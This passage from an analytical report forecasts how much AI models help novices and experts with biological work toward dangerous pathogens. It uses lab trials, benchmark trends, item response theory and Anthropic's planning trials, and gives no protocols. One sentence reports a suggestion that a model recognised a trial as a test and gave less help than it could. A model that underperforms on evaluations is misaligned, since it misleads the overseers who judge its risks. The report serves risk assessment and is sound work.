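The 2025 trial did not detect an effect on completing the core tasks. It gives fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple the success of novices like these, working in a supplied laboratory over eight weeks. That evidence applies only to this setting. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that a novice could design an experiment with a model and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which would avoid many of the practical obstacles in the trial.

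The trial does not support a third statement, that later models will have no effect. Its confidence interval accounts only for chance differences between the groups. Even if Active Site had recruited 10,000 people and measured the effect of o3 and Claude Opus 4 almost exactly, a forecaster would still have to work out how much better the next models are and how much that improvement would help a novice.

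A trial that finds no significant uplift can be a poor guide to later models. In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. In 2025, its trial of Claude Opus 4 on planning tasks gave an uplift ratio of about 2.5. The two trials used different participants and tasks, and the later one had only eight to ten people per condition, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, anyone who had taken the 2024 result to mean that later models would give no significant uplift on written tasks would probably have been wrong within about a year.

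A single improvement could also change the result of the laboratory trial. In the model group, 14 people completed virus production, which required success at cell culture first, but only four of them also completed molecular cloning. If a better model had helped the other ten complete cloning, 18% of the group would have completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. That ratio of 2.8 would be statistically significant in a trial of the same size. Better help with cloning could have added at most those ten people, and some of them might have failed whatever advice they got. But some of the failures do seem to come from the models, because *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice.

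However, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If the main obstacle is learning to do things by hand, better written advice may not help much. But this evidence is only suggestive, because using the same model more is different from using a better one.

Repeating the trial with newer models would test these possibilities directly. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Until someone does, the 2025 result is best used as a starting point, with a ratio of about 1.3 or 1.4 as the central guess for the models of that time and wide uncertainty in both directions.

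## Extending benchmark trends to future models

Biology benchmark scores already exist for models going back to late 2022, so a forecaster can look for a trend and extend it:

1. Choose benchmarks that cover skills relevant to the forecast question and leave the best models room to improve.
2. Plot each model's score against its release date, or against a capability index such as Epoch's. All scores should come from the same questions, prompts and tools.
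3. Fit a curve, usually to the best score at each date, because someone planning an attack could pick the best model.
4. Extend the curve to the date or index value of interest, with an interval that allows for having chosen the wrong curve as well as for noise in the scores.
5. Test the method by hiding the newest models, fitting the curve to the older ones and seeing how well it predicts the hidden scores.

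The choice of benchmarks and the choice of curve cause most of the trouble.

### The main biology benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes biology tests for AI developers. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 221 of the questions include an image, and that the organisers removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Zhang and colleagues describe a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and the model has to identify all the true ones.

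A question counts as correct only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly, which keeps scores low. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 26% of the questions right. At 90%, they get 53%. A fairly modest improvement in judgement can therefore double the score.

Against the virologists' average of 22.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in its October 2024 version and o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week with two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio also ran it on three other tests of its own:

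| Benchmark | What it covers | Experts | GPT-5.5 checkpoint, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, often with images | 22.1% on average | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | All below the checkpoint | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | All below the checkpoint | 64.7% |
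| World Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge, with written answers | Under 15% | 53.2% |

The expert figure for World Class Bio comes from Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, who wrote the second part of Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. One expert did match or beat the checkpoint on that test, but answered only two questions. Earlier OpenAI models had already outscored all the experts on every test except VCT. The percentage of experts beaten would therefore stay at 100 even if the models kept improving.

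SecureBio also tested the checkpoint on computer-based design tasks, giving it software tools to use. It did well but set no records, and it refused too often on the protein design tasks for SecureBio to draw firm conclusions. Three biologists then spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. They found that the models tended to discuss dangerous topics in general terms and hold back practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the models help novices, but that experienced people may still benefit from high-level direction.

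LAB-Bench, an older benchmark, covers everyday biology research. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has more than 1,900 tasks, such as finding facts in papers and databases, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and planning experiments. The original used multiple-choice questions, while the new version mostly requires open answers and often requires the model to find the source document itself. Accuracy on the same kinds of task was 26 to 46 percentage points lower in the new version, depending on the model and task. A chart that joined the two versions would therefore misleadingly show a sharp drop in biology skills in 2026. Running the same models on both versions shows how much of the drop comes from the new questions.

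Models have even more room to improve on some newer tests. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks in the company's life sciences benchmark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*.

### Why scores on the same test differ

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives VCT scores of 55% to 61% for "the latest models", well above SecureBio's record of 52.0%. The higher figures most likely come from the 101 questions without images. SecureBio's 52.0% is for the full set, and it plots text-only scores separately. Kimi K3, the open-weight model in Reflection's trial, scored 50.5% on the text questions alone. It would be surprising if an open-weight model had come that close to SecureBio's record on an equally hard set, so text-only scores probably run higher.

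But this is an inference, because the newspaper describes the test as having 322 questions and doesn't give the subset, the prompts or the names of the models. Newer models or different settings could also explain the gap. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports and found that they sometimes give results for different variants of VCT. If a forecaster puts 43.8% for o3 and 61% for a 2026 model on the same chart, the increase might come from removing the images rather than from better models.

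Refusals can also create or hide a trend. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% when refused questions were left out, compared with 53.2% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while the checkpoint refused about 5%. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4's score drops to about 48%, and the checkpoint scores higher. Leaving out refused questions is fair only if they are about as hard as the rest. It becomes very unreliable when a model refuses most of a test, as Claude Opus 4 did with over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

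Neither rule works well when a model refuses but still helps. In some of the protein design tasks, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint declined and offered a safer alternative, but its description of the alternative included much of what the original task required.

### Choosing and testing a curve

The simplest forecast extends past scores in a straight line. VCT scores rose from 33.6% in October 2024 to 43.8% with o3 in April 2025, or 1.7 points a month. At that pace they would pass 100% in early 2028, which is impossible. Progress would probably slow well before then, because the questions that models still get wrong tend to be the hardest.

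An S-curve avoids impossible scores by levelling off:

score at time t = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets how fast scores rise, and t₀ is when the score reaches half of L. The ceiling could be below 100%, for example because some answer keys may be wrong. SecureBio has noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagree with the experts' answers.

Early scores contain very little information about L. These two invented curves both pass through 5% at the start and 15% a year later:

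| Years from start | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 49% |
| 4 | 87% | 57% |

During the first year the curves never differ by more than about a tenth of a point, far less than the noise in real scores. By the fourth year they are 30 points apart. Scores from more first-year models would barely help tell the curves apart, because the difference only shows up once progress starts to slow.

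A straight line fitted to only the VCT scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 predicts a best score of 64% in April 2026, and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% fitted to the same two scores predicts 65%. The actual best score was 52.0%, so the two curves were off by 12 and 13 points. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have been off by 8. Two scores are far too few for a serious fit, but any curve should have to beat a forecast of no change on models it was not fitted to.

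The shape of the trend is still unclear with the 2026 score added. An S-curve through all three scores levels off at about 54%, which would mean that progress on the test is almost over. If o3 had scored 40% instead of 43.8%, a difference that a change of prompt could plausibly cause, the curve would level off at about 75%.

For April 2027, the S-curve that levels off at 54% gives a score of 53%. Continuing at the pace of the year to April 2026 gives 60%, and returning to the earlier pace gives 72%. These projections are only an illustration because they rest on three scores, but most of their spread comes from the choice of curve. The margin of ±0.3 points that SecureBio reports for the 52.0% score does not include that uncertainty. It presumably reflects only variation between repeated runs, since chance in which questions are on the test already gives a standard error of about 2.8 points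 for 322 questions.

A forecaster with scores for dozens of models can test a curve more thoroughly by repeating the test with several cut-off dates, each time hiding the models released after that date. Hiding models at random makes the test too easy, because the curve then only has to fill gaps between known scores. If several curves pass, the forecast interval should cover the predictions of all of them.

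### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) covers 60 benchmarks that major developers use in their technical reports and finds that many saturate quickly.

Scores on biology benchmarks have followed the same trend. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of VCT more than quadrupled over that period, and three tests that rely more on recall showed signs of saturation. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes many of the biology tests that SecureBio tracks as "pretty much saturated".

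Beating the experts is a different matter from saturation. On VCT the best models are well above the average virologist but miss almost half the questions, so the test can still separate a better model from a worse one. To put benchmarks on a common scale, Justen calculates the share of the distance between the expert score and 100% that a model has covered:

(model score − expert score) / (1 − expert score)

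On VCT, this gives o3 28% and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint 38%. The scale makes it easier to compare tests with different expert baselines, but the ceiling is still a problem.

Replacing saturated tests is getting harder. Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, points out that experts can't write reliable answer keys for questions that are too hard for them. He suggests asking models to predict the results of new experiments and checking the predictions against those results. SecureBio also plans a successor to VCT. But each new test starts a new series of scores, which forecasters then have to connect to the old one.

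### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, helps with both saturation and changes of test. It looks at each question separately instead of using only the total score. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied a common version of it to AI systems playing video games. In this version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

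P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. Researchers estimate all these values together from a table of which models got which questions right. As with Epoch's index, only differences on the scale are meaningful.

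Take an easy task with a difficulty of −1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, and let a be 1.5 for both. As ability rises, the chances of success are:

| Ability | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 82% |

As ability rises from 1 to 3, success on the easy task rises by less than 5 percentage points and success on the hard task rises by 45. On a benchmark with nine easy tasks and one hard one, the average score would rise from 86% to 95%. The model would have gone from almost always failing the hard task to succeeding half the time, but the change in the average would look like the final gains on a nearly solved benchmark.

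The same formula shows how useful each task is for measuring a model. Statisticians define the information in a task as a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P, the chance of success, is 50%. At an ability of 3, the hard task carries about 100 times as much information as the easy one, so an evaluator could drop the easy task and lose little information.

The ability scale has no ceiling, so a forecaster can extend the trend in ability and then use the formula to turn the projected value into a chance of success on each task. The forecaster can also add new questions to the scale if some models have answered both old and new ones. Epoch's Capabilities Index applies a similar method to whole benchmarks, and SecureBio uses Epoch's method for its own Bio Capabilities Index. Cai says trends in biology seem to line up with those in other fields, which gives some support to using a general index where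 biology scores are scarce.

The method has weaknesses too. It gives each model a single ability number, so it assumes that a stronger model is more likely to succeed at every task. Real models can fail easy questions and pass hard ones, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo add a measure of how consistently a system does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. The method also can't predict when models will start to solve a task that none has ever solved, because the data show that the task is hard but not how hard. And the trend in ability, like any other trend, can speed up or slow down.

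The method also needs many models' answers to individual questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Few outsiders could do the same for biology, because three of the four SecureBio tests in the table above are not public (Mueller and Donoughe, *2025 in Review*, 2026).

### RAND's comparison of model generations

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (August 2026) used item response theory and a taxonomy for interpreting tasks to study what AI can newly do in biology. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a frontier of tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

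A benchmark's average score can flatten even while models are still improving at biology. If every recent model already does well on most of the tasks, the average has to flatten, and the useful trend is the one on the frontier tasks.

Some of the concentration follows from arithmetic, however. If models already get a task right 99% of the time, their score on it can't rise by more than one percentage point, so once the easy tasks are done, further gains must come from harder ones. Steady progress in ability would produce the same pattern, as the worked example shows. The pattern therefore doesn't show that progress is speeding up, or that developers are improving dangerous skills in particular.

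The link between benchmark scores and risk is more important than the trend in scores, but less certain. The tasks are relevant in theory, which is weaker support than evidence that people who get help with them go on to succeed in a laboratory. A forecaster can still use the results to decide which tasks to follow. A rise in scores on difficult tasks that resemble a known obstacle in laboratory work is better evidence of future uplift than the same rise in an overall average.

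### What a trend in scores leaves out

A steady trend in benchmark scores supports the limited conclusion that, if progress continues, future models will probably answer more questions of this kind correctly under the same test conditions. The conclusion is stronger when scores rise together on several benchmarks from different organisations.

Test conditions rarely stay the same, though. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code substantially raised scores on several kinds of task. On tasks with DNA sequences, tools also narrowed the gaps between models. Comparing an old model without tools to a new one with them would make the gain from tools look like an improvement in the model. Software limits can also lower scores, as when GPT-5.2 Pro got artificially low scores on some tasks because OpenAI's interface did not accept the necessary file types.

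SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings, which makes the scores easier to compare. But a setup that suited the models of 2024 may understate what a 2026 model can do with better tools, which real users will have. Keeping two series is safer, one with fixed settings to track changes in the models themselves and one with the best setup available at each date to better approximate what a user could get.

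Benchmark questions also become less useful if a model saw the answers in training, because its score then partly reflects memory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, where developers collect training data. Keeping questions private reduces this risk but prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

Benchmarks also cover only part of the skill, so better scores don't show whether models are improving at the rest. Cai points out that VCT measures only a single exchange, and LABBench2 leaves out physical work and projects that last for days or weeks. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this kind of gap "construct underrepresentation" and lists it among the main threats to a test's validity.

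Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* applies this objection even to benchmarks designed around practical laboratory skills, arguing that they miss so much real-world complexity that it is hard to know what their saturation implies for risk. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* takes a more worried view and presents the rise of the Bio Capabilities Index as a key signal that models are lowering the barrier to misuse. The rise is good evidence that models know more biology and reason about it better, but to estimate uplift numerically, a forecaster also needs data on how people perform with models of different ability.

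## Predicting human uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to link benchmark scores to human performance with a regression, a formula that researchers fit to past cases. Each case is one human trial. The researchers take the uplift that the trial measured and the benchmark scores of the model that people used in it, then look for the weights that best turn scores into uplift:

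U = β₀ + β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, and BM₁ to BMₙ are the model's scores on n benchmarks. Each weight β is the change in U when the corresponding score rises by one point and the others stay the same. β₀ is a constant that such regressions normally include, though Vaccaro and colleagues omit it from their shorthand. The fitted formula is the surrogate model. For biology, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining graduate-level biology exams with a test of how reliably a model follows instructions.

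Suppose the constant is 0.5, each point on a biology test adds 0.02 and each point on an instruction test adds 0.005. These numbers are invented. A model that scores 40 on the biology test and 80 on the instruction test has a predicted uplift of 1.7. If its successor scores 50 and 90, the prediction is 1.95. A developer that runs a human trial whenever the prediction reaches 2 would not run one for the successor, but would if its biology score were 55.

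Vaccaro and colleagues would also run occasional trials as spot checks. Without them, a surrogate that predicts too little uplift would prevent the trials that could expose the error.

They did not fit the formula to any data. Six months later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, still found the public evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical threshold. The main obstacle is the small number of trials. A trial with 153 people is still only one case in the regression, and Vaccaro and colleagues' table has only nine ratios for biological tasks. These cover four tasks, and three of the ratios are for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With three cases, a regression with a constant and two benchmarks can fit almost any results perfectly, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that the formula works.

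Benchmark scores also tend to rise together as models improve. If two scores have always risen together, the data can't show which one matters for uplift, and the prediction becomes unreliable as soon as they diverge. Vaccaro and colleagues intend the surrogate for a "new minor model version", where the scores stay close to those in past trials. Predicting uplift for a whole new generation is harder.

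### Anthropic's repeated trials

The closest thing to a repeated measurement is a series of trials in which Anthropic asked people to write a detailed laboratory plan for reconstructing a virus. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card describes the participants as "PhD-level experts", so the trials measure what experts can do on paper. The consultancy Deloitte designed the task and the grading scheme. Graders scored each plan from 0 to 1 and counted its critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would probably make the plan unworkable.

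The card confirms the three ratios in Vaccaro and colleagues' table, and later cards add two more models:

| Model | Released | Score with the model | Score without | Ratio | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.403 | about 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.498 | about 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.668 | about 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
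| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.52 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.64 | 0.37 | about 1.7 | 4.3 |

The first three scores without a model are calculated by dividing the score with the model by the ratio. The text of the Opus 4.6 card gives no ratio. Anthropic lists a virology trial of the same kind for Mythos Preview, and the scores of 0.64 and 0.37 appear to come from it. The failure count is from *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. Another summary, *claude mythos preview*, gives 11.6 failures for the control group.

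Anthropic gave participants two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. More time helps participants with or without a model, so Anthropic compared each model with the control group from its own trial. That is the right choice, but the ratios then reflect differences between the control groups as well as between the models.

The choice of control score changes the apparent trend. On the published ratios, uplift seems to be levelling off. Dividing all three scores by the Opus 4 control score instead gives ratios of 1.47, 1.82 and 2.44, and uplift then seems to be speeding up. This second calculation is also flawed, because it credits Opus 4.5 with the benefit of two extra days.

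In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 group an average score of 0.61, not the 0.668 it published earlier, and 5.6 critical failures instead of 5.8. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would drop from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below the ratio for Opus 4, so it would no longer rise between the two models.

### Projecting the series

Someone who had only the first three ratios could still try to forecast the next ones. Counting from the release of 3.7 Sonnet, the three models came out at about months 0, 3 and 9. The least-squares line, which makes the squared errors as small as possible, is:

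U = 1.44 + 0.065 × months

The line gives 2.82 for November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5. A line through only the last two points rises by 0.025 a month and gives 2.27. A parabola through all three points gives −1.13, which is impossible because a ratio of two positive scores can't be negative.

| Method | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all three points | 2.19 | 2.33 | 2.82 |
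| Line through the last two | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| Parabola | 1.70 | 1.34 | −1.13 |
| No change from Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Trial result | about 1.5 to 1.9 | about 1.7 | |

The result for Opus 4.6 is an estimate because its participants had three days. Their control group probably scored somewhere between the two-day and four-day groups, and dividing 0.52 by those two groups' scores gives 1.9 and 1.5.

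Both lines predicted too much uplift for both models. For Mythos Preview, the line through all three points was off by about 0.6 and the line through the last two by about 0.35, while assuming no change was off by about 0.25. The parabola happened to do well on Opus 4.6 but did badly on Mythos Preview. A line would also have predicted too much uplift a year earlier. The line through 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 predicts a ratio of 2.8 for Opus 4.5, and the trial measured 1.97.

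The three-point line gives a standard 95% prediction interval of −5.5 to 11.1 for November 2026. An uplift of −5.5 is implausible, but the interval is this wide because fitting a straight line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error. Any narrower forecast needs information beyond these three points, such as knowledge of other trials or of how the score works.

The score cannot exceed 1, so if the control group scores 0.37 again, the ratio can be at most 2.7, and no model could reach the projected 2.82.

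Critical failures followed a different trend from the ratios, falling almost linearly over the first three trials by about 0.42 a month. Extending that line predicts 4.8 failures for Opus 4.6, which had 6.6, and 3.9 for Mythos Preview, which had 4.3. For Mythos Preview, the line was much more accurate than a forecast of no change. It reaches zero in about January 2027. The ratios therefore suggest that uplift has been flat since mid-2025, while the failure counts suggest that experts using the newest models could soon write plans with few serious errors. The failure counts are probably more relevant to whether a plan would work, but like the ratios, they mix the effect of the model with the effect of extra days.

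Anthropic has released several models since April. It judges that Claude Sonnet 5 gives "limited" uplift to people who lack the ability to develop biological weapons, but "limited" is too vague to plot. A live forecast based on the series would also need to include any comparable trials in the system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Noise between trials

Prediction is difficult partly because a ratio can change a lot between trials of the same model. The two ratios for 3.7 Sonnet on acquisition plans, 2.1 and 1.5, differ by 0.6. That difference is larger than the increase from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 on the virus task, and four times the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

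Small groups explain some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's acquisition trial used groups of eight to ten contractors, who had up to two days. In the trial that included Opus 4, that model's ratio of 2.5 was statistically significant, but the ratios of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were not. With groups that small, a few stronger participants in one group may account for an apparent gain of 70%.

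The projection is very sensitive to noise of this size. If the starting value for 3.7 Sonnet were 1.5 instead of 1.32, the three-point line would give about 2.6 for November 2026. If it were 2.1, the line would slope slightly downwards and give 1.8. These are not real alternatives to the measured value, because the acquisition task is different from the virus task, but they show that one unlucky trial could turn a rising trend into a falling one.

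Anterola and colleagues give a similar warning. They point out that Anthropic reported the ratios without confidence intervals, and that the rise to 1.97 and the weaker result for Opus 4.6 may both be noise. They also suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial as a test and given less help than it could have. Different time limits seem a simpler explanation, although no published evidence settles the question.

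Testing old and new models in the same trial gives a fairer comparison between generations than running separate trials, because all participants have the same task and time limit. Anthropic did this in another trial, in which molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Participants with a model scored about twice as high as the internet-only group, with no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But the trial had only twenty participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two models.

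### Would benchmarks have predicted the results?

A surrogate needs benchmark scores and uplift results side by side. Anterola and colleagues compile such a table for seven models. The columns most relevant to a surrogate are these:

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Evidence on uplift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 30% | No significant uplift |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 |
| GPT-5 | about 41% | Expert testing, no ratio |
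| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | No ratio |
| GPT-5.5 | about 52% | "Modest" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

Only two of the seven rows contain a ratio. The GPT-4o row seems to be a mistake, because it cites RAND's trial, which used an older model.

Results from two models are enough to fit a line relating test scores to uplift, but not enough to trust it. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, uplift rose by 0.15 and the test score by about three points, or about 0.05 of uplift per point. At that rate, the four-point rise to Opus 4.6 should add 0.2. But Anthropic's own system cards put Opus 4.5 at 47.7% and Opus 4.6 at 48.3%, a rise of 0.6 points, which would add only 0.03. Using a benchmark as a surrogate for uplift, like fitting a trend line, requires scores measured under the same test conditions.

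Anthropic's figures allow a slightly better check, because the company ran the benchmarks and the trials itself:

| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.7% | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.845 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.912 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Experts' plans with the model | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

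From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose slightly, and the score on SecureBio's questions about unusual biological engineering rose from 52.4% to 60.3%. But the experts' plans got worse. A surrogate that gave both benchmarks positive weights would have predicted better plans.

The long-form tasks matched the experts' results more closely. In these tasks, the model works alone through the many steps of designing and obtaining a virus, which is much closer to what the experts had to do. Scores on both tasks fell with Opus 4.6 and rose again with Mythos Preview, as did the scores for the experts' plans. A surrogate should probably include this kind of benchmark. However, the match covers only three models and could turn up by chance if enough benchmarks were checked, and the shorter deadline may be the real reason for the dip. Task 2 scores are also close to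 the maximum, which leaves little room to track further progress.

All these results concern text. A surrogate fitted to written trials can predict the results of other written trials, but it may not predict success in the laboratory. Anthropic warns that written plans "may correlate poorly to real-world execution", and the 2025 laboratory trial found only weak signs that models good at such questions help novices succeed.

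### Novices with models, and models alone

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues shows another reason benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to uplift. It tested novices and models on the same sets of computer-based tasks, so it shows how much of a model's ability carries over to the person using it.

The ten non-scientists worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without, so each person served as their own control. The 47 people with science backgrounds were each in only one group and typically did one long coding or design task. People in the model group could switch between several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and request research reports from Gemini Deep Research. The control group had the web without AI summaries.

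The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the chance of one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U in Vaccaro and colleagues' formula is about 3.5. The gap between the odds ratio and U is small at these low scores but grows quickly as accuracy without models rises. If that accuracy were 40%, the same odds ratio would mean accuracy of about 73% with models and a U of only 1.8.

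Uplift varied widely by task. With models, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Both times they overtook the experts, who worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one coding task, the score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. But on the long-form virology tasks, people with models scored lower than people without them (0.534 versus 0.582). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

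Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio, S, is the performance of people with a model divided by that of people alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. If S is below 1 and the model alone outperforms people alone, people would have done better to copy the model's answers.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
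| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored only about half as high as the models alone. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of very difficult academic questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on more open-ended problems. That may be so, but the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online. Participants could also search the web. It would be unwise to base a forecast on this result.

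Refusals don't seem to explain most of the gap. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past the safeguards. A more likely cause is that people did not know when to trust the answers. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who checks a correct answer on an expert topic may well end up rejecting it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

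### How uplift could rise without a new model

If people can get better at using models, uplift can rise even when the models stay the same. A simple formula separates the two sources of growth:

performance with the model = H + c × (A − H)

H is the performance of people alone, A is the performance of the model alone, and c is the share of the gap between them that people close with the model's help. If c is 0, the model doesn't help. If c is 1, people using the model do as well as the model alone, and c can exceed 1 if they add something of their own.

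On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% alone and 27.7% with models. If o3's score of 43.8% stands for the models they used, they closed about 58% of the gap. The other rows in this table are hypothetical, with 52.0% taken from SecureBio's best result in April 2026:

| Scenario | Model alone | Share of gap closed | Novices with the model | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 43.8% | 58% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
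| Better model, same users | 52.0% | 58% | 32.5% | 6.4 |
| Same model, better users | 43.8% | 80% | 36.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 52.0% | 80% | 42.6% | 8.4 |

In this example, teaching people to close 80% of the gap adds more uplift than a year of model progress. On a written test, the teaching could be very simple, because anyone who copies the best model's answer closes the whole gap.

Nobody has shown that users are improving this fast. Zhang and colleagues found that on most benchmarks, the scores of people using models rose as they worked, but this may only mean that people make progress when they have more time. They did not test whether the same people used models better after two months of practice. Users also have less room to improve in this way in a laboratory, where copying an answer isn't enough and they have to carry it out by hand.

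Benchmark scores measure only A. If c rises because people gain experience, or because developers build tools that take less skill, a surrogate fitted to 2025 trials will predict too little uplift for 2027 users. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials record or vary participants' familiarity with models, their tools and their chances to learn, and a surrogate could include these as extra terms. A cheaper first step would be to repeat an old written trial with the same model and new participants, half of them trained to use it. The difference between the two groups would measure how much uplift people could gain from practice alone.

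## Finding which failures newer models would remove

A regression on benchmark scores may predict that people will do better with the next model, but it doesn't show why they failed with the last one. A forecaster can also examine the causes of those failures. If people failed because a model gave them a wrong answer, and newer models answer the same question correctly, some of those people would now get further. A better answer might not have helped people who failed because they contaminated their samples.

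The method has five steps:

1. Divide the task into steps that each leave a visible result, such as a request for materials or a notebook entry.
2. Count how many people completed each step, and find where most of them dropped out.
3. Use the notebooks and chat transcripts to sort those failures into wrong advice and poor handling.
4. Put the questions that led to wrong advice to newer models, and have specialists grade the answers.
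5. Recalculate the success rate without the failures that newer models would remove.

Failures don't divide neatly into those that newer models would remove and those that would remain. Some people get a wrong answer because they left out information the model needed, and a newer model might ask for it. Others get a right answer but don't believe it. Still others never consult the model, and a newer one can't help them unless they do.

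Hong and colleagues recorded much of the data this method needs in their 2025 laboratory trial. They kept participants' notebooks and chat logs. They also tracked 22 steps, seven in molecular cloning and five in each of the other three main tasks.

### Why success at the end can stay near zero

If a task has five steps and a person has to get all of them right, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. When every step has the same chance of success, p, the chance of finishing is p⁵. The last column applies this to a group of 77, the number of people who had models in the 2025 trial:

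| Success at each step | Success at all five | Expected finishers out of 77 |
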